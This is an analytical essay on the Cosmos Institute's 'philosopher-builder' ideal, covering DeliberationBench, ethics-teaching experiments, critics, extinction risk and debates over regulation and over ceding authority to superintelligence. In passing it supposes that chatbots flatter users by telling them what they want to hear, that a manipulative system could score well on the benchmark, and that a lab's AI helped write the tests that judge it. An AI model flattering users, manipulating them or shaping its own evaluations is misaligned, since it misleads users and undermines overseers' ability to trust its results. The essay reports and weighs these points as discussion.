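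DeliberationBench, a test of how AI changes people's political opinions, has the most detailed published results. It uses deliberative polling as its standard for good influence because this doesn't require agreement about which opinions are right. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then give their views again. If conversations with AI change people's opinions as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the influence is healthy.

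For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six AI models and one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the AI, while the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the changes with those in four earlier deliberative polls.

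About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on how chatbots should behave. On both sets of questions, the average shifts tended to match those in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

But deliberation in the original polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, though the researchers did not confirm this.

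The benchmark shows that a builder can turn a philosophical standard into a measurement, a step McCord's own examples leave out. It does not measure autonomy directly, so a manipulative system that happened to push people in the same direction as the polls would score well. The researchers accept that AI may change minds through a different process, and they warn developers against training models to match the benchmark. The institute and the free-speech organization FIRE jointly funded part of the work, alongside two other backers.

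Priori, another funded project, shows users the assumptions hidden in an AI's answer. A chatbot's reply reflects choices of tone, emphasis and values that the user normally doesn't see. Priori lists these choices beside the answer as controls that the user can adjust. Someone who asks for advice on caring for an elderly parent might find that the answer put the parent's independence ahead of safety, and reverse the order. Priori's developer, Steven Molotnikov, is studying its effects with another grantee, Cathy Fang.

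*DimSteer* (2026) tested a similar tool, which turns differences between possible drafts into adjustable controls. Participants' responses supported the idea that it is easier to recognize an option than to think of one, but participants were divided on whether the tool gave them more control. Priori also relies on software to select which assumptions to show, so a user could adjust every control and still miss an important assumption that was not shown. The symposium report likewise called the ability to steer a model "essential but insufficient".

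Several newer projects build the user's judgment into the product. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 list includes Hold Me To It, which lets students write their own limits on how they use AI, and Preference-First Medical AI, which finds out what patients value before it recommends a treatment. The list also includes a Socratic prototype for medical decisions that builds directly on Koralus's paper.

In Consider, an Oxford project for discussing divisive moral questions, users state an opinion, choose how disagreeable they want the AI to be, and argue with it for ten minutes. According to Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*, when the team held a seminar with 16 people, even the experts instinctively tried to beat the chatbot when they were supposed to be reflecting. A feature that seems Socratic in design can thus lead users to treat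 it as a debating contest, and only a trial will reveal this.

The institute reports that by the end of 2025 its grant program had grown to 140 builders and researchers, its fellows had produced 34 research papers, and it had backed eight people to start companies. It calls those eight "philosopher-builders" in its year-end letter, although McCord told the symposium that nobody in the world is one yet. These totals can't show that philosophy changed what anyone built, because people applied with projects already in mind.

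### Whether studying ethics changes conduct

Independent experiments on ethics teaching come closer to answering that question, with mixed results. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. All then said what they would do in 11 situations involving matters such as collecting user data and reporting problems.

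The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid cars' pollution from inspectors. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was small, and it measured only what people said they would do. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, which may have narrowed any gap. Still, the result counts against the hope that a statement of principles will change engineers' decisions. McNamara and colleagues suggest that a vivid precedent may influence those decisions more than a code of ethics does. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were, though students who follow such news may simply be more careful.

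In a study at the University of California, Riverside, a philosophy class changed what food students bought. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students into two groups. One read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a related video. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases over about $5, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

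The result is more convincing because Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, but it does not show that the philosophical argument was responsible. All the instructors who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians, the optional video showed factory farms, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it is unclear which part of the teaching worked. The effect seems to have lasted for a while, since Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data.

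*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), a follow-up with 730 students, again reported a drop in meat-eating. Everyone read the same article and joined a discussion, and half also watched the video. The researchers note that a separate team, Jalil and colleagues, found a similar effect in 2020.

These studies support McCord's belief that philosophical teaching can change what people do. They also suggest that such teaching works best when it is about a particular act. The students heard a case against something they did most days, and could easily act on it at their next meal. A seminar on autonomy is more general, and two engineers who took it seriously might change their products in opposite directions. More philosophy may not help either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional ethicists behaved no better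 than other people of similar background.

An engineer also rarely decides alone. As McNamara and colleagues recount, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating devices. They told management but not the authorities, and the cars went on sale anyway.

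## What supporters and critics have said

Much of the public support for the philosopher-builder comes from people with some tie to McCord or his institute, and they don't all support the same thing.

### Who supports the idea

Joe Lonsdale, the investor who interviewed McCord in December 2024, is one of the more independent commentators. In his notes to the episode, Lonsdale writes that many people building AI have no grounding in the principles of Western civilization, and he praises the institute for giving technologists "pro-liberty values". McCord defends a broader cause when he presents the pillars as conditions for holding any moral view, so a Confucian engineer, for example, could accept his version and reject Lonsdale's.

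Caroline Green called McCord inspirational in their interview, partly because he had put his own money into the work. Some of that money supports the Oxford institute that produces her podcast, so her praise isn't independent.

Some builders are enthusiastic about the idea. Commenting on the July 2025 essay on the Cosmos Institute blog, a software engineer who had quit a history PhD twelve years earlier wrote that building startups without philosophical grounding had been demoralizing. Others said they were already working in this spirit. These comments show that the idea appeals to people who felt out of place in the industry, but they don't show what any of the commenters built afterwards.

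Harry Law defends the ideal at more length in *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*, an interview with the venture fund Form Ventures. He works for the Cosmos Institute and was previously a researcher at Google DeepMind. Law argues that first principles distinguish philosopher-builders, whereas investors usually look for traits such as resilience. He names LinkedIn, Stripe and Ethereum as examples. As early cases of philosophy-to-code, he cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a chatbot on written principles, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add context to posts. The list is so broad that the term seems to fit almost any successful company with a clear purpose.

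Law also says that early modern thinkers such as Locke were theorists whose ideas other people turned into constitutions. This is good history, but it weakens the case for combining both roles in one person. If Locke could leave the drafting to others, an AI company could hire philosophers and leave the engineering to its engineers. Many are doing so, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). McCord could reply that an adviser won't be in the room for most design choices, and that engineers need some philosophy to recognize when to ask for help. That is a reason to teach them some, though perhaps less than he has in mind.

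In 2026 the institute recruited eight senior research fellows to study the three pillars. Five work at AI companies: Séb Krier and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind, Houda Nait El Barj at OpenAI, Matthew Botvinick at Anthropic and Ben Bariach at Microsoft. Krier was once head of regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Bariach leads work on frontier safety. The other three are the philosophers Seth Lazar and Harvey Lederman and the political economist Andrew Hall. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* gives the fellows' jobs and interests but quotes no endorsement from them. Their membership suggests that serious people find the questions worth studying, but neither joining the group nor taking one of the institute's grants commits anyone to McCord's answers.

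### Snell's case against reason as an umpire

In The New Atlantis in fall 2024, the philosopher R. J. Snell shares McCord's wish for a path between doom and boom and agrees that philosophy belongs in decisions about AI. But he thinks McCord's philosophy is too thin to guide those decisions.

Snell criticizes a passage in the Cosmos Institute's early-2024 essay on a "third way", where McCord wrote that reason must act "as an umpire among the various competing views". Snell replies that an umpire who understood only the physics of a moving ball couldn't call a game. The umpire would also have to know what the players were trying to do, and think the game worth playing. Snell argues that reason as a neutral instrument can likewise work out how to reach a goal and test arguments for consistency, but can't establish which goals are worth having. He follows Thomas Aquinas in assigning that task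 to prudence, the practical reasoning that guides voluntary action. Prudence, on this view, has to start from an account of what a good human life contains.

Snell takes the next step in his argument from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. For Aristotle and the medieval philosophers, ethics explained how people could get from what they are to what they would be if they fulfilled their nature. Enlightenment thinkers gave up the idea that human nature has such a goal, but still wanted a morality. They couldn't derive one from people as they are, since morality is supposed to improve people. So they turned to reason, which Snell thinks has no content of its own.

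Snell sees the same problem in McCord's nightly reading. He argues that the great books disagree with each other, and a reader who notices this may become a relativist or a nihilist as easily as a wise person. To weigh the books' claims, he says, a reader needs a tradition, meaning an inherited body of argument about what matters. The books can then challenge and enlarge that tradition. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition and points out that McCord's reading list skips the Middle Ages, when much of it developed.

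Snell is right about the umpire passage, but the rest of McCord's essay has more content than he allows. McCord criticizes rationalists for reducing reason to calculation and effective altruists for putting the choice of ends beyond rational inquiry. Both criticisms are close to Snell's own. McCord had also given a short account of the good before Snell's essay appeared, when he told the Athens conference in June 2024 that living well consists of activities such as reasoning and friendship.

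McCord later conceded part of the argument. In the Cosmos Institute's 2026 question-and-answer session, he called the pillars "substantive commitments", giving up any claim to judge from a neutral standpoint. But he also said that the institute wants to keep conditions open so that people can find their own path, which Snell would probably still see as procedure.

The difference could matter to a builder deciding whether to make a companion chatbot. An Aristotelian might refuse even if customers wanted one, because friendship is something people do together. A builder relying only on the three pillars would find it hard to object if users, on reflection, endorsed having a chatbot companion. McCord could object, but he would have to draw on his remarks on Aristotle rather than the pillars.

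McCord sees the disagreement among great books as useful. In the 2025 interview with Green, he describes three models of the best life: the heroism of Achilles, the contemplation of Socrates and the piety of the Bible. He admits they conflict and says many great leaders made their own synthesis. He doesn't explain how to tell a good synthesis from a bad one, which is what Snell wanted to know.

At a Harvard panel in September 2026, two builders who took philosophy seriously expressed views of the mind that would give a designer opposite starting points. According to Boles (2026), in *Is there a philosopher in the house?*, Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback program, said that the human mind doesn't differ in kind from a monkey's and that he had always liked the idea of the mind as a computer. Ken Archer of Microsoft drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that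 human thinking is distinct.

Snell has a similar problem, however, because he concedes that Aristotelianism is one tradition among several and that many people will find it false. An engineer who grew up in none of them still has to choose. MacIntyre answers in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that followers of one tradition can prove it superior by solving problems that followers of a rival recognize but can't solve in their own terms. Judging this requires knowing both traditions well, which is a good reason to read books that disagree. Snell's argument is therefore stronger against reading without commitments than against reading widely.

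### Objections from readers

Readers of the institute's blog have raised more practical objections. One commenter on the July 2025 essay called it idealistic to expect business owners to put human flourishing above their own interest. The commenter also thought democracy owed less to founders like Franklin than to new technology, journalism and the constant adjustment of competing interests.

McCord has a partial reply. Drawing on Adam Smith, he told Green that people need to develop a sense of their long-term interest, and that markets without this moral development produce opportunists. He also expects philosophical founders to do well commercially. His example is Vitalik Buterin, who launched the Ethereum network with a white paper so compelling, McCord says, that some of the best minds worked for him for free. One famous success is weak evidence of how such founders usually fare. Long-term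 self-interest also discourages harm only where the harm eventually hurts the company, and a company whose chatbot slowly weakened its users' judgment might never lose a customer over it.

Another commenter agreed that every product contains a theory of human nature, but saw no reason why the product with the better theory should win in the market. The commenter cited Betamax, the videotape format that lost to VHS despite its reputation for better pictures. But early VHS tapes recorded for two hours and Betamax tapes for one, and many buyers cared more about that. A builder whose thoughtful product fails may likewise have misjudged what people need. Even if the commenter is right, the objection counts only against McCord's hope that examining one's goals will bring commercial success, not against the duty to examine them.

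The same commenter argued that builders' ideals don't account for the constraints on users, especially at work. The commenter cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use. Suppose an assistant cuts the time needed for a report from a day to an hour, and its designer hopes that employees will spend the rest of the day thinking. Their manager may ask for eight reports instead. McCord's insistence that builders keep revising their commitments helps a little, since a builder who visited the office would learn of the extra work. But redesigning the assistant would not change the manager's targets, which cause the problem.

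In the 2026 session, Eugene Yiga asked whether an ideal that assumes some familiarity with Mill, Tocqueville or Heidegger appeals only to people already "inside the tent". McCord answered that the depth is deliberate, but admitted that he used more jargon than he needed in his early essays. He added that accelerationists also have jargon but have compressed their ideas into slogans. He said "build faster" spreads more easily than "cultivate judgment", but he would rather make the longer argument well than compete on slogans.

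This policy is reasonable for a training program but less satisfactory for a movement that wants to shape the tools everyone uses, because users who can't follow the builders' reasoning can't dispute it. An institute committed to decentralization has a particular reason to explain itself to those users.

Another reader, signing as Substack Joe, asked what the institute had added to Aristotle, Mill and Tocqueville. McCord replied that the pillars don't need to be new, and that he would distrust anyone who claimed to have invented a wholly new account of flourishing in 2026. He said the new work is putting old commitments into practice, since Mill never had to ask whether the harm principle could go into a model's training objective. The reply is convincing within limits. It also means that people should judge the institute by its products, and there is still little evidence about them.

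### The dispute with people who fear extinction

In the early-2024 essay, McCord reduces the effective altruists' case to an equation in which even a tiny probability of doom, multiplied by an infinite loss, equals an infinite loss. But *p* × (−∞) = −∞ for every probability *p* above zero, so a 90% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance come out equally bad, and the equation gives no reason to reduce the risk.

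Some longtermists have argued along similar lines, but with finite numbers. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom assumed that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. McCord is right that such arguments let very small probabilities outweigh almost everything else.

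Many people who worry about extinction don't think the probability is tiny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). A 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so the case for worrying doesn't depend on infinite losses or distant generations. Hubinger's estimate may be far too high, but a critic has to show why, and McCord's equation doesn't address that question. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is closer to McCord's order of priorities.

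McCord has since spoken about these fears in different ways. In October 2025 he told Green that many of the "so-called godfathers of AI" were in hubristic awe of their own creation, a comment on their motives that doesn't answer their arguments. He was more careful in the 2026 session. Asked whether superintelligence would be safe, he said that nobody could take this for granted, and that he would trust very capable systems only as far as people could still correct, question and refuse them. Many safety researchers also want people to keep that control, but they add that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Some conclude that developers should slow down until somebody does.

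In the Cosmos Institute's launch announcement of September 2024, McCord rejected a pause as impossible in an open society and unwise, since humanity would have lost a great deal by pausing before Darwin or Einstein. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something narrower than a halt to science. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI while people went on using current, safe systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing McCord names as a source of rationalism, co-founded the institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants to spread the work over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

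The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is a better comparison than Darwin. Biologists in open societies adopted it voluntarily, then went back to work under safety guidelines.

Events in 2026 have also made McCord's dismissal of a slowdown look too quick, since the heads of two leading AI companies evidently think one is worth attempting. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported pacing development.

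Their support doesn't prove that a worldwide pause is possible, and Amodei acknowledges that China's cooperation would be hard to get. McCord's fear of a global authority has some merit as an objection to a long international ban, because somebody would have to watch for cheating. But it hardly applies to a short halt at one company after a specific failure, which would be much like the adaptive reform he says he favors.

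### Whether character can replace rules

Besides his complaint about the EU's AI Act, McCord has two other objections to relying on regulation. He expects that once AI becomes a partisan issue, people will argue about how much to regulate it and nobody will ask what it is for. He also told Green that people without moral development end up needing rules for what to do.

McCord's idea has considerable merit. Much of what he cares about is beyond what any workable law could enforce, so it depends on the builder's judgment. An inspector can check whether a tutoring app leaks children's data, for example, but not whether it leaves them more curious.

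McCord's own sources make it hard to argue that good character is enough. In his early-2024 essay, he credits Locke and Montesquieu with seeing limited, constitutional government as a crucial means of guiding progress. He also wants to imitate the way the American founders translated philosophy into law. James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and the founders divided power because they did not expect good character to be sufficient.

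The case for rules is strongest where one developer can harm people who never chose its product. A scrupulous company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so good character is a disadvantage unless everyone faces the same limit. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, raising the average builder's wisdom won't prevent it. Outsiders also can't observe a founder's character, though they can read test results.

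Some builders themselves support outside oversight. Huamani reports that Amodei wants government intervention and outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", and that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements. Other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Walther (2026) argues in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* that humanity can't rely on a handful of companies to prevent disaster.

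McCord could answer that large companies like rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That is a reason to apply rules only to the most powerful systems, but it doesn't show that the builders of those systems need no rules.

### Letting AI do the philosophy

McCord assumes that builders must do their own philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2 November 2026) proposes to supply it on demand. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a prototype called Pensatura, in which AI systems investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer. It records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and later inquiries can challenge either. For arguments in formal notation, a proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows. The prototype processes about two billion tokens (small chunks of text)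 a day.

Clay gives the example of a laboratory whose AI research system helped write the tests used to judge it. The laboratory must decide how far to trust that system with its work. Under McCord's approach, the laboratory's leaders would have prepared for this decision through years of reading and practice. With Pensatura, they would ask the question and get an answer that, if the project succeeds, would be good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on that question.

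McCord usually objects that people who outsource moral deliberation lose the ability to do it. This objection carries less weight when the decision mainly affects others. Patients want the surgeon who will make the best choice, even if another surgeon would learn more from making it, and the public could say the same of an AI laboratory. But the laboratory's leaders would still have to judge whether Pensatura's answer was any good. They could use a proof checker to confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. They would need some of the training McCord recommends to question the premises.

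Justin Weinberg, editor of Daily Nous, which published the proposal, is ambivalent about it. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and he worries about what such technology might replace.

Later that month a larger dispute broke out over handing decisions to AI. On 11 November, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence and thought this better than everyone dying. Two weeks later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang defended human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei replied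 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

McCord does not appear in the news coverage of the dispute, although the dispute concerns his central worry and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a founding fellow of his institute. His view is easy to infer from his 2025 interview with Green. In it, he explained the case for outsourcing moral judgment to AI, which is that human reasoning is biased and AI may well do better. He called the arguments formidable but said they ignore the moral development each person has to go through individually.

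That answer fits some disputed cases better than others. Mills reports that supporters of a handover cite self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the evidence shows they are safer. McCord could agree, since he doesn't mind being a bad navigator and the passenger still chooses the destination. He would have more reason to object to an economy that Amodei described in 2024 as one possibility, where AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly. Even if Amodei is right that the systems could derive their standards from human values, people would no longer work out for themselves what deserves a reward.
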